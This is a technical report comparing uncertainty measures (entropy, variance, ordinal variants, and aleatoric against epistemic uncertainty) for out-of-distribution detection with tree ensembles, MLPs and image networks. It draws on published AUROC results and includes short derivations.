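In the fullest comparison, on tabular data, entropy detects OOD inputs better than variance. The advantage is clear with gradient-boosted trees (GBT) and small with neural networks. In image experiments, the two perform almost equally. Using the order of the classes improves detection with GBT, mainly on datasets with ten classes, but slightly worsens it with neural networks. This section compares only epistemic uncertainty (EU) scores, to keep the choice between entropy and variance separate from the choice between total and epistemic uncertainty.

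### The tabular experiment

Haas and Hüllermeier used 23 datasets that are common in research on ordered classes, ranging from 74 rows (Pyrimidines) to 4,898 (White Wine) and with between three and ten classes. They split each dataset into ten parts and ran ten rounds, each time training an ensemble on nine parts and using the remaining one as ID test data, so that every part was tested once. In each round, an equal number of rows from the Year MSD song data served as the OOD inputs. The reported AUROC is the average over the ten rounds.

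Every ensemble has ten members. Haas and Hüllermeier built tree ensembles with LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost, changing only the row subsampling from the default settings. They also built ensembles of MLPs with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, trained for at most 200 passes over the data (Haas, 2025, *Machine Learning-Based Prescriptive Analytics for Automating Expert Ratings*). Within each ensemble, all six measures use the same predictions, so differences between them cannot come from differences in classifier quality.

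Results on the smallest datasets are noisy. A tenth of Pyrimidines is seven or eight rows, so each AUROC depends on 49 or 64 pairs of inputs. With LightGBM, the standard deviation of the AUROC over the ten rounds is about 0.26 for every measure.

### Entropy against variance on tabular data

Haas and Hüllermeier conclude that entropy-based measures have "a clear edge" over variance-based ones. Ord-ent ranks first with all three tree libraries, and entropy also beats variance with MLPs.

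The averages below were calculated for this report from the published AUROCs for each dataset. A rank of 1 is best, and tied measures share a rank.

| Measure | LightGBM: mean AUROC | LightGBM: average rank | MLP: mean AUROC | MLP: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ord-ent | 0.748 | 2.0 | 0.733 | 2.7 |
| ent | 0.714 | 2.7 | 0.737 | 2.6 |
| var | 0.713 | 3.6 | 0.705 | 5.7 |
| bin-ent | 0.702 | 3.5 | 0.743 | 1.4 |
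| ord-var | 0.690 | 4.0 | 0.719 | 4.6 |
| bin-var | 0.639 | 5.2 | 0.727 | 4.0 |

The MLP columns cover all 23 datasets, while the LightGBM columns leave out LEV, New Thyroid and Obesity and cover 20. Including those three does not change the order of the LightGBM means for ord-ent, ent, var, bin-ent and bin-var.

Var uses the class order but ent does not, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of choosing entropy over variance. The label-wise pair (bin-ent and bin-var) and the ordinal pair (ord-ent and ord-var) do isolate it, because the two scores in each pair are based on the same yes/no questions and differ only in how they measure the uncertainty of the answers. With LightGBM, the entropy score's mean AUROC is about 0.06 higher in both pairs.

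Bin-ent beats bin-var on 19 of the 23 datasets with LightGBM, loses on three and ties on one. If the two measures were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand times, according to a sign test, which counts wins and losses but ignores their size. Ord-ent beats ord-var on 17 of 20 datasets. Ent beats var on only 15 of 23, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five.

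With MLPs the gap is much smaller, about 0.015 in each pair, but on every dataset bin-ent is at least as good as bin-var and ord-ent is at least as good as ord-var. Bin-ent has the highest AUROC, alone or tied, on 21 of the 23 datasets.

Some individual gaps between entropy and variance are far larger than the averages. On ERA, the MLP ensemble scores 0.926 with bin-ent and 0.752 with var. On ESL, which has nine classes like ERA, LightGBM scores 0.596 with bin-ent, which is better than guessing, and 0.325 with bin-var, which is worse.

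Among datasets with thousands of rows, var beats ent by the most on Abalone, where LightGBM scores 0.818 with var and 0.720 with ent. Var probably leads there because it uses the class order, not because variance detects better than entropy. On the same data, all three measures that use the order (var, ord-ent and ord-var) beat all three that ignore it, and entropy beats variance in both the binary variants (0.671 against 0.631) and the ordinal variants (0.795 against 0.783).

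These rankings differ sharply from those for finding mistakes on familiar inputs. Haas reports that, with MLP ensembles, the EU of var ranks first for finding both wrong predictions and large errors. The same score ranks last of the six for OOD detection. Someone who chose a measure by how well it finds mistakes, a test that requires only ordinary labelled data, would therefore pick the worst of the six for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

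### Results on images

In their June 2024 paper, Sale and colleagues compared ent, bin-ent and bin-var on images, using ensembles of five neural networks. The classes have no order, so var and the ordinal measures do not apply. The AUROCs are averages over five runs:

| Training images | OOD images | ent | bin-ent | bin-var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (digits) | 0.895 | 0.894 | 0.882 |
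| FashionMNIST (clothing) | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.969 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR10 (objects and animals) | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.760 | 0.745 | 0.761 |
| CIFAR10 (objects and animals) | CIFAR10.2 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

No gap is larger than 0.016, while the results for MNIST and SVHN have standard deviations of about 0.02 between runs. Entropy is slightly ahead on the clothing networks, and bin-var is level with ent on SVHN. The CIFAR10.2 result doesn't distinguish the measures because all three are almost perfect. Such high scores are surprising because CIFAR10.2 is a newer collection of images from the same ten classes. The networks may be responding to some difference in how the images were prepared.

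These results are close to what Haas and Hüllermeier found with MLPs, where entropy's lead was also around 0.015. On CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues found a lead of 0.004 to 0.010 for ensembles. The large gap in the tabular results appears only with trees. None of these studies used trees on images, so we cannot tell whether the type of model or the type of data matters more, but the MLP results suggest it is mainly the model.

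Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested ent and bin-var alongside other ways of measuring disagreement. They used six types of model, each of which produces several predictions per image. One was an ensemble of five separately trained networks, and the others included dropout and cheaper ensembles whose members share weights. They trained every type ten times. The table shows four of their six measures, with AUROCs averaged over the model types:

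| Training images | OOD images | ent | bin-var | Wasserstein distance | Generalised Hartley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaShip | Ships from other datasets | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.886 |
| SeaShip | Corrupted ship images | 0.825 | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 0.766 | 0.769 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR10 | FashionMNIST | 0.864 | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.880 |

Ent and bin-var each lead on two of the four tests. Wang and colleagues also ran a Wilcoxon test on every pair of measures for each type of model. Their published totals imply that ent had more significant wins than losses against bin-var on both ship tests and on FashionMNIST, but more losses than wins on SVHN. Its advantage was largest on FashionMNIST, where it won with all six types of model.

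The Wasserstein distance significantly beat both measures with every type of model on all four tests. It adds up the members' absolute distances from the single prediction closest to all of them. Bin-var squares the distances before adding them, so a few large disagreements can outweigh many small ones. Suppose two members differ by 0.3 on each of two classes for one input, and by 0.2 on each of four classes for another. Bin-var is higher for the first input (0.045 against 0.04), while the Wasserstein distance is higher for the second (0.4 against 0.3).

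The generalised Hartley measure did better still. It is calculated from the set of all predictions that stay between the lowest and highest probabilities the members give each class. With two classes, it equals the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities for either class. The amount of computation grows quickly because it involves every possible group of classes. Ten classes make 1,024 groups, and each additional class doubles the number.

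Replacing ent with the Wasserstein distance raised the AUROC by between 0.009 and 0.052. On every test except FashionMNIST, this gain was larger than the difference between ent and bin-var. For networks on images, then, comparing only entropy and variance may miss a better option. A plausible explanation, according to Wang and colleagues, is that the Wasserstein distance reflects the geometric spread of the predictions. They did not test tabular data or ordered classes, and Haas and Hüllermeier did not test either of these alternative scores.

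In genomics, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, describe the standard deviation or variance of the members' predictions as the usual score for an ensemble of networks. For a single yes/no question, such as whether a protein binds to a stretch of RNA, both give the same AUROC, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Summed over several classes, they can rank inputs differently, because bin-var adds squared values and so gives large disagreements more weight than a sum of standard deviations does.

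In that study, Saran and colleagues also compared ensembles of ten networks with Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight. The Bayesian networks responded most consistently to OOD data, and the ensembles responded less specifically.

### Why entropy might detect better

This may be because entropy gives more weight to disagreement about classes to which the ensemble assigns low probability. Toure and Stephens used this property to build a score for rare classes, and a short derivation explains why it holds.

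The EU of ent is the members' average KL divergence from the averaged prediction. For one class k and one member m, it contains the term p_m(k) log [p_m(k) / p̄(k)]. Let d be the member's distance from the average, so that p_m(k) = p̄(k) + d. For small x, log(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2. With x = d / p̄ and terms in d³ left out, the term becomes:

(p̄ + d) log(1 + d/p̄) ≈ (p̄ + d)(d/p̄ − d²/(2p̄²)) ≈ d + d²/(2p̄)

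Averaging over the members removes d, because distances from an average cancel out, and turns d² into the variance of the members' probabilities for class k. Call this variance V(k). Summing over the classes gives:

- EU of ent ≈ ½ Σ_k V(k) / p̄(k)

Bin-ent adds the matching term for the answer "no", whose probability has the same variance and an average of 1 − p̄(k). Since 1/p̄ + 1/(1 − p̄) = 1/(p̄(1 − p̄)), the result is:

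- EU of bin-ent ≈ ½ Σ_k V(k) / [p̄(k)(1 − p̄(k))]

The same step works at each cut between ordered classes. Let W(k) be the variance of the members' probabilities that the class is k or lower, and let F̄(k) be their average:

- EU of ord-ent ≈ ½ Σ_k W(k) / [F̄(k)(1 − F̄(k))]

The corresponding variance measures are Σ_k V(k) for bin-var and Σ_k W(k) for ord-var. The entropy versions therefore use the same disagreements but give more weight to questions where the ensemble's predicted probability is close to 0 or 1.

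This weighting can change which of two inputs gets the higher score. Suppose two ensemble members predict whether two borrowers will repay. The first borrower is a familiar borderline case, and the second is unlike anyone in the training data.

| Borrower | Member 1 | Member 2 | bin-var | ent, approximate | ent, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
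| Unfamiliar | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.0032 | 0.0142 | 0.0154 |

Bin-var ranks the familiar borrower as more uncertain because the members' probabilities are 0.10 apart for that borrower and 0.08 apart for the unfamiliar one. Ent gives the unfamiliar borrower a score three times as high because the members' estimates of that borrower's chance of default differ by a factor of five.

Entropy detects better if unfamiliar inputs make ensemble members disagree more about which classes are almost impossible than familiar inputs do. This is an assumption about how ensembles behave, but a plausible one, because plentiful training data should make the members agree about those classes on familiar inputs, and nothing forces them to agree on unfamiliar ones.

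The explanation does make a prediction that the published results can test. Boundary suppression gets worse with more classes, so entropy's lead over variance should grow. The table gives the mean AUROC of bin-ent minus that of bin-var, again calculated here, over all 23 datasets:

| Number of classes | Datasets | LightGBM | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| 4 to 7 | 13 | 0.059 | 0.014 |
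| 9 or 10 | 6 | 0.100 | 0.027 |

The lead grows with the number of classes for both types of model, but one dataset accounts for much of each figure in the last row. Without ESL, the LightGBM figure falls from 0.100 to 0.065, and without ERA, the MLP figure falls from 0.027 to 0.016. With those datasets removed, the lead differs mainly between three classes and more than three. Having many classes isn't enough alone to produce a large gap, since the gap is tiny on the image datasets FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, which have ten classes each.

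### Does class order help?

Haas and Hüllermeier ran the test only to check that their ordinal measures performed about as well as the others, because OOD detection concerns inputs rather than labels. The abstract of the version published in March 2026 calls the measures "competitive". But ord-ent came first with all three tree libraries, which needs an explanation.

Comparing each ordinal measure with its label-wise counterpart isolates the effect of order. With LightGBM, ord-ent has a mean AUROC 0.046 higher than bin-ent, and ord-var is 0.052 higher than bin-var. About two thirds of ord-ent's gain comes from the four datasets with ten classes: Abalone, Auto MPG, Machine CPU and Pyrimidines. On Machine CPU alone, the AUROC rises from 0.432 with bin-ent to 0.726 with ord-ent. The table, calculated here from the same 20 datasets as before, separates these four from the rest:

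| Measure | Ten classes (4 datasets) | Fewer classes (16 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| ord-ent | 0.772 | 0.743 |
| var | 0.772 | 0.698 |
| ord-var | 0.694 | 0.690 |
| ent | 0.652 | 0.729 |
| bin-ent | 0.618 | 0.723 |
| bin-var | 0.545 | 0.662 |

The three measures that use class order perform best with ten classes, while the three entropy measures perform best with fewer. Ord-ent belongs to both groups, which is why it has the best overall average.

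The evidence that class order helps is weaker than the evidence that entropy detects better than variance. Ord-ent beats bin-ent on 15 of the 23 datasets, loses on seven and ties on one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in ten. Ord-ent also does better with XGBoost and CatBoost, but those results come from the same 23 datasets and similar models, so they add less evidence than two independent experiments would.

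The gain probably arises because members disagree over longer distances on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose there are ten classes, and one member gives two of them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while another gives the same two 0.3 and 0.7. On a familiar input, the two classes might be 5 and 6, because the training data show roughly where on the scale such inputs belong. On an unfamiliar input, they might be 2 and 9. Bin-ent gives both inputs an EU of 0.165. Ord-ent gives the familiar input 0.082, because the members disagree at only one cut, and the unfamiliar input 0.576, because they disagree at seven.

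De Vente and colleagues made a similar argument about damaged slices of retinal scans. The argument fits the results for ten classes, since members can be further apart on a longer scale. With three classes, two members can be at most two cuts apart.

But MLPs do not show the effect. Ord-ent beats bin-ent on only two of the 23 datasets with MLPs, and loses on 16. The losses are small, about 0.01 on average, but a split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the four datasets with ten classes, where the explanation predicts a gain, ord-ent scores 0.016 lower than bin-ent.

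The three variance measures show the same contrast between trees and networks. From bin-var to ord-var to var, the measures give more weight to the distance between classes. Mean AUROC rises in that order with LightGBM (0.639, 0.690, 0.713) and falls with MLPs (0.727, 0.719, 0.705). Disagreement between distant classes may therefore be a sign of unfamiliar inputs in these tree ensembles but not in these networks.

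## Total or epistemic uncertainty, and why trees and neural networks differ

The tabular scores compared so far all measured epistemic uncertainty (EU). Switching to aleatoric (AU) or total uncertainty (TU) can change the AUROC much more than switching from entropy to variance. On tabular data, EU is the best of the three for multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) and usually the best for gradient-boosted trees. For networks trained on images, EU came last in two studies. Most of this pattern follows from how confident each individual ensemble member is about an unfamiliar input.

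### Far from the training data

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a unit's weighted sum if the sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise. This makes the network linear in pieces, and the number of pieces is finite. If an input moves away from the data in a straight line, it eventually enters the last piece on its path and stays there. From then on, the raw score that a member gives to class k changes at a constant rate with the distance t:

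s_k(t) = a_k t + b_k

The network converts raw scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. The ratio of two class probabilities is then:

p_i / p_j = exp[(a_i − a_j) t + (b_i − b_j)]

Unless two classes tie for the fastest-rising score, the ratio of one class's probability to every other's grows exponentially, and that class's probability approaches 1. With two classes whose scores differ by t, the leading class has a probability of 0.73 at t = 1, 0.95 at t = 3 and 0.99995 at t = 10, while the entropy of the prediction falls from 0.58 to 0.19 to 0.0005. This confidence comes only from extending a trend and has no support in the training data.

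AU therefore tends to zero far from the data. Whether EU does too depends on whether the members extend their trends towards the same class. With ten members, two classes and entropy as the measure, three cases look like this:

| Input | Members' predictions | AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, borderline | ten at (0.6, 0.4) | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Far away, members split | eight at (1, 0), two at (0, 1) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
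| Far away, members agree | ten at (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AU and TU are both highest for the borderline familiar input. Only EU is highest for the second input. None of the three detects the third input.

A decision tree behaves differently because it only compares features with thresholds. If its highest income threshold is 90,000, an applicant earning 95,000 and one earning ten million reach the same leaf, provided their other features match. A boosted model adds up the values of many leaves, but the sum also stops changing once the input has passed every threshold. Malinin and colleagues saw this in a toy problem with three classes arranged in spirals, where the predictions at the edge of the data continued unchanged into the empty region outside.

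A tree ensemble is thus as uncertain about a distant input as it is about the nearest edge of its data. If borrowers at that edge repay seven times in ten, the members keep predicting roughly 0.7 at any distance, and AU stays at about 0.61. Haas and Hüllermeier tentatively use this to explain why EU is not always the best score for trees. They suggest that unfamiliar inputs end up in leaves that hold a mixture of classes, which raises AU. This explanation is incomplete, because a leaf at the edge can also hold a single class, in which case the trees are as confident as the networks.

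### AU, EU and TU on the tabular data

Haas and Hüllermeier published AUROCs for the three parts of ent on the same 23 datasets and song data as before, and these can be used to check both halves of the explanation. The last row averages all 23 datasets.

| Dataset | Rows | LightGBM: AU | EU | TU | MLP: AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Wine | 4,898 | 0.705 | 0.986 | 0.853 | 0.000 | 0.977 | 0.478 |
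| Abalone | 4,177 | 0.675 | 0.720 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 0.799 | 0.105 |
| ERA | 1,000 | 0.222 | 0.989 | 0.258 | 0.244 | 0.903 | 0.258 |
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | 194 | 0.874 | 0.381 | 0.854 | 0.000 | 0.878 | 0.601 |
| TAE | 151 | 0.834 | 0.643 | 0.850 | 0.018 | 0.906 | 0.461 |
| Mean of 23 | | 0.581 | 0.723 | 0.599 | 0.062 | 0.737 | 0.475 |

The MLP columns fit the extrapolation account very well. AU has an AUROC below 0.05 on 16 of the 23 datasets, so the members are more confident about almost every song than about almost every familiar input. EU beats both AU and TU on all 23. But its AUROC is also below 0.5 on five datasets, of which New Thyroid and Machine CPU are the worst. The third case in the earlier table would produce this result.

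Reversing the sign of AU for the MLPs, so that extreme confidence counts as a warning sign, would give a mean AUROC of 0.94, better than any of the eighteen scores as they stand. The reversed score would still be a poor choice for deployment, because the results below imply that it fails badly on images.

The mean EU for LightGBM is almost the same as for the MLPs, but the two model families differ in AU. With the trees, AU is above 0.5 on 16 datasets, as the mixed-leaf explanation predicts, and below 0.5 on the other seven. EU scores best on 16 datasets, AU on four and TU on three.

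The lowest AU scores for LightGBM, between 0.08 and 0.22, are on ERA, ESL, LEV and SWD. On these datasets the edge leaves must be less mixed than the rest. This would happen if the classes follow the features closely, so that inputs with extreme values on every feature mostly belong to the extreme classes and the doubtful cases lie in the middle. On ERA, EU still separates the songs almost perfectly, because the members disagree about the exact class probabilities at the edge.

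The opposite happens on Wisconsin Breast Cancer, where the members disagree more about familiar patients than about songs, and EU falls to 0.381 while AU reaches 0.874. Small training sets probably contribute, because members that fit each tree to a random half of fewer than 200 rows will disagree about familiar inputs too. The three datasets on which AU beats EU by more than 0.05 (this one, TAE and Pyrimidines) are all that small. But so are Grub Damage and Triazines, where EU beats AU by 0.12 and 0.29.

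The comparison between entropy and variance also depends on whether the score uses TU or EU. With LightGBM, bin-ent's lead over bin-var shrinks from about 0.06 with EU to 0.014 with TU. For the MLPs, bin-var leads by 0.004 with TU. Entropy's advantage on tabular data therefore comes almost entirely from its epistemic part. This agrees with the earlier derivation, in which entropy gives more weight to disagreement about nearly impossible classes. TU mixes that disagreement with the members' own uncertainty, which can easily obscure it.

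### The earlier case for EU with boosted trees

Malinin and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for EU in 2020. They used eight classification datasets with two classes each and between 10,108 and 399,482 rows, and scored inputs by ent. For three of the datasets, measurements from CT scans took the place of the song data. These are the AUROCs for ensembles that differ in their random rows:

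| Dataset | TU | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Amazon | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Click | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Internet | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| KDD-Appetency | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| KDD-Churn | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| KDD-Upselling | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Kick | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The mean rises from 0.64 to 0.92. A second kind of ensemble, which adds random noise to each boosting step instead of sampling rows, did about as well, except on Amazon, where its TU scored 0.86 and its EU only 0.74. Malinin and colleagues also tested ten regression datasets, measuring uncertainty by variance. The EU of the row-sampling ensembles was never worse than TU there, and its mean AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for TU, so the preference for EU does not depend on using entropy.

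The order reversed for finding mistakes on familiar inputs, where TU had a higher prediction-rejection ratio than EU on all eight classification datasets (0.72 against 0.49 on Adult, for example). Mistakes can come from noise in the data or from the model's lack of knowledge, and TU includes both.

The gain from EU was 0.28 here but only 0.12 with LightGBM on the ordinal datasets. Dataset size is a likely reason, since the largest ordinal dataset has under 5,000 rows, fewer than half as many as the smallest dataset here. With plenty of data, ensemble members agree closely on familiar inputs, so even modest disagreement stands out. More data does not reduce the noise that keeps the TU of familiar inputs high. Malinin and colleagues also observed that EU was far smaller than AU in their toy problems. When that happens, TU ranks inputs in nearly the same order as AU, so adding EU to AU loses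 most of the information in EU.

With tree ensembles, EU also gave false alarms near the borders between classes in the spiral problem. The members placed their thresholds at slightly different points there, so they disagreed even though training data lay on both sides. This did not happen in the heart-shaped problem described earlier, where both features were categorical, so the members had no continuous threshold to place.

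### When the members are already unsure

Image networks often react to unfamiliar inputs in the opposite way to the tabular MLPs. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They tested the ensemble on nine sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from photographs of similar objects to tissue samples and random noise. In their results, ent gives these AUROCs:

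| OOD images | One network | AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ImageNet classes | 0.782 | 0.798 | 0.779 | 0.797 |
| Caltech-45 (objects) | 0.861 | 0.882 | 0.838 | 0.882 |
| Openimage-O (varied photographs) | 0.862 | 0.883 | 0.835 | 0.881 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.896 | 0.917 | 0.820 | 0.911 |
| Mean of nine sets | 0.860 | 0.881 | 0.835 | 0.882 |

EU did worse on average than the entropy of a single network and took five times the computation. AU, the worst score for the tabular MLPs, was nearly the best here. Its AUROC of 0.881 means that the networks usually spread their probability more widely on unfamiliar images, so reversing the score's sign would lower the AUROC to about 0.12.

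This is consistent with the argument about ReLU networks, which concerns inputs far from the data in a straight line. The song data can lie many standard deviations outside the range of the tabular features. But pixel values have fixed limits, and a photograph of an unfamiliar animal still contains fur, eyes and leaves that also appear in the training images. The photograph can resemble several known classes without lying far along any trend.

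Xia and Bouganis attribute the weakness of EU to the strength of AU. TU cannot exceed log K, so EU cannot exceed log K − AU. With two classes and an average member entropy of 0.673, EU can be at most 0.020. With 200 classes the limit is much looser, but broad predictions still tend to overlap, which lowers EU. If two members each spread their probability evenly over four classes and share three of them, EU is 0.173. If two members confidently predict different classes, EU is 0.693. An image on which every member is uncertain can therefore have a lower EU than a familiar image on which two members confidently disagree.

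EU also added little to AU. On most of the sets that Xia and Bouganis examined, familiar and unfamiliar images with the same AU had similar EU, though EU was slightly higher for unfamiliar images of textures. The exception was ImageNet-O, where EU was the best of the entropy scores. Its makers selected images that a trained ResNet confidently misclassifies. ImageNet-O resembles the song data in that the ensemble members are confident, which leaves room for them to disagree with each other.

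Although disagreement contributes little, an ensemble detects better than one network. Xia and Bouganis argue that this is because each member is itself a detector, and averaging detectors that err on different inputs cancels some of the errors. They support this with Jensen's inequality. Suppose two members' scores translate into probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 that an unfamiliar image is OOD. The log losses are 0.105 and 1.204, with an average of 0.655. The averaged probability is 0.6, and its log loss is 0.511. The combined loss can never be higher than the average loss, but it can be higher than the best member's, and the inequality gives no guarantee about AUROC.

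The explanation suggests averaging a better score than entropy across the ensemble. Xia and Bouganis tried energy, which is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the raw class scores, before softmax. One network reached a mean AUROC of 0.886 with energy, higher than the whole ensemble with TU, and averaging energy over the five networks raised it to 0.902. Energy depends on the overall level of the raw scores, which none of the six measures can reflect because softmax removes it.

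Aldomà and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about EU in 2026. They trained five small image networks on CIFAR-10, each about 68% accurate, and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers from SVHN. The house numbers tended to have high TU, but their EU was not systematically higher than that of the CIFAR-10 images. EU rose with AU, but for a given AU, the average EU fell when the test set contained more house numbers, so the networks disagreed less on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 images with the same AU.

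In another test, Aldomà and colleagues removed the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest. EU did worst, and AU did better. This is weaker evidence about OOD detection than it looks, because networks that are 68% accurate get about 26 of every 80 familiar images wrong, so the mixture contains more ordinary mistakes than house numbers. A score can do well by finding those mistakes, and AU and TU usually beat EU at that. The direct observation about EU does not have this problem, but it comes from weak networks, for which many familiar images are hard. Aldomà and colleagues cite three earlier studies, including a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in which aleatoric scores also detected unfamiliar images better than epistemic ones.

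Even when it is unclear how the ensemble members will react to unfamiliar inputs, there is a reason to prefer EU. Unlike AU and TU, it had a mean AUROC well above 0.5 in all three tests: 0.72 for the boosted trees, 0.74 for the tabular MLPs and 0.83 for the ImageNet networks. AU ranged from 0.06 to 0.88 and TU from 0.48 to 0.88. The tests are too different to compare in detail.

### How the making of the members limits their disagreement

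EU can measure only as much disagreement as training allows between ensemble members. Malinin and colleagues tested this by building a "virtual" ensemble from a single boosted model of 1,000 trees. They took the partial sum after every fiftieth tree in the second half of training and treated the ten results as members. This takes a tenth of the computation needed to train ten models, but the members share at least the first 500 trees, so only the later trees can make them disagree about an unfamiliar input.

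Epistemic uncertainty was much smaller in the virtual ensembles. On the eight classification datasets, its mean AUROC was 0.91 for ten independent models trained with the same noise method and 0.84 for the virtual ensembles, still far above the 0.64 for the independent models' total uncertainty. On the regression datasets, where the score was variance, it fell from 0.78 to 0.56, and on one of them, Energy, from 1.00 to 0.32. Malinin and colleagues attribute the smaller loss in classification to categorical features, which seemed to make the virtual members more diverse in preliminary tests.

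A random forest, by contrast, trains its trees independently, so dividing it into smaller groups does not hurt detection. Splitting one forest of 1,000 trees into ten groups of 100 gave a mean AUROC of 0.84 for EU on the same classification datasets, the same as training ten separate forests.

Neural networks can also share parts, and the result is not always worse. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* starts from one large pretrained network and breaks each of its weight matrices into a set of directions and a list of numbers that scale them. All members keep the same directions. Each member learns its own scaling numbers, along with its own small offsets and final layer. In a test with four members trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the values of ent were:

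| Ensemble | Part | Mean on familiar images | Mean on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks | EU | 0.110 | 0.354 | 0.825 |
| Separately trained networks | TU | 0.451 | 1.247 | 0.819 |
| Shared directions | EU | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.827 |
| Shared directions | TU | 0.578 | 1.728 | 0.839 |

Sharing the directions cut EU on unfamiliar images to about a fourteenth and left the AUROC unchanged. Members that barely disagree can still make a good detector if they disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In the virtual tree ensembles, EU shrank and its ranking of inputs also got worse. However, the results for shared directions come from a single run, and the differences in AUROC are small.

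These figures support the paper's preference for EU in OOD detection only for the separately trained networks, where EU beats TU by just 0.006. In the ensemble with shared directions, TU does better by 0.012. EU makes up only 1.5% of that ensemble's TU on the unfamiliar images, compared with 28% for the separate networks, so its TU is almost entirely AU. These networks, like those of Xia and Bouganis, make less confident predictions on unfamiliar images.

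Forcing the members further apart can make them less accurate. A separate experiment on photographs of 102 kinds of flower varied the random change made to each member's scaling numbers before training. With no change, the members started and stayed identical, so EU was exactly zero. Changes of 0.1% to 1% produced an average EU of about 0.04 and raised accuracy from 90.8% to almost 95%. A change of 10% nearly tripled the EU, to 0.106, but reduced accuracy to 76.3%. Much of the extra disagreement therefore came from members that had become worse at recognising flowers.

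## How far the ranking depends on the dataset and the kind of shift

On the tabular benchmark, AUROC depends far more on the dataset than on which of the six measures is used. With MLPs, EU perfectly separates the songs from the cars in Auto MPG, but on New Thyroid it ranks most songs below most in-distribution patients, with an AUROC of about 0.17. All six measures give nearly the same result in both cases. The kind of shift probably matters just as much, but this benchmark cannot test that because all its out-of-distribution rows come from the same song data.

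### Datasets against measures

Haas and Hüllermeier publish results for each dataset, so these effects can be compared directly. The figures below are for EU. The LightGBM gaps exclude ord-var on LEV, New Thyroid and Obesity.

| | LightGBM | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest AUROC of ent across the 23 datasets | 0.381 and 0.989 | 0.174 and 1.000 |
| Median gap between the best and worst measure on a dataset | 0.097 | 0.022 |
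| Median standard deviation of ent over the ten rounds | 0.09 | 0.19 |

AUROC varies much more between datasets than between measures. With LightGBM, on the 20 datasets with all six results, differences between dataset averages account for 90% of the total squared distance from the overall mean AUROC, and differences between measure averages account for 3%. The remaining 7% comes from measures that do unusually well or badly on particular datasets. With MLPs, differences between dataset averages account for more than 99%.

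All six measures are tested on the same datasets, so a large dataset effect cancels when one measure's score is subtracted from another's, and the comparison remains valid. The 7% is more of a problem because it is over twice the measures' own share. With trees, a measure's average lead is therefore a poor guide to which measure will do best on a new dataset.

How hard a dataset is depends on which of the two types of model is used. The table gives the lowest and highest EU scores among the measures.

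| Dataset | Rows | Classes | LightGBM | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Thyroid | 215 | 3 | 0.937–0.953 | 0.164–0.175 |
| Automobile | 205 | 7 | 0.912–0.939 | 0.562–0.570 |
| ESL | 488 | 9 | 0.325–0.607 | 0.388–0.398 |
| Machine CPU | 209 | 10 | 0.338–0.726 | 0.171–0.237 |
| Eucalyptus | 736 | 5 | 0.556–0.653 | 0.978–1.000 |
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | 194 | 5 | 0.335–0.524 | 0.807–0.907 |

If we rank the 23 datasets by the AUROC of ent, once for each type of model, the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.18. With this many datasets, it would have to reach about 0.41 to be significant at the 5% level. We can therefore infer little about how well networks detect the songs on a dataset from how well trees do.

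Malinin and colleagues found a similar spread with the same kind of test. The EU of their row-sampling ensembles scored from 0.45 on Kin8nm to 1.00 on Energy, both regression datasets. It scored 0.74 on their wine-quality data, whereas the EU of var in the later study scored 0.96 on Red Wine and 0.94 on White Wine. Both studies used boosted trees and song data, but Malinin and colleagues predicted the quality score as a number and tuned their models.

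### Size, classes and noise

Dataset size explains part of the spread. With LightGBM, ent averages 0.79 on the eight datasets with at least 1,000 rows and 0.68 on the eight with fewer than 250. With MLPs, the averages are 0.79 and 0.65. But more rows do not guarantee good detection. Among the eight largest datasets, ent with MLPs ranges from 0.36 on SWD to almost 1 on Red Wine.

How far apart the measures are depends more on the number of classes. With LightGBM, the gap between the best and worst measure averages 0.07 on datasets with three classes, 0.10 with four to seven and 0.22 with nine or ten. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because with more classes the measures can differ more in how they weight disagreements. The classes in the four ten-class datasets also come from dividing up a continuous quantity, such as an abalone's age or a car's fuel economy, so these datasets cannot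 separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of how the scale was divided.

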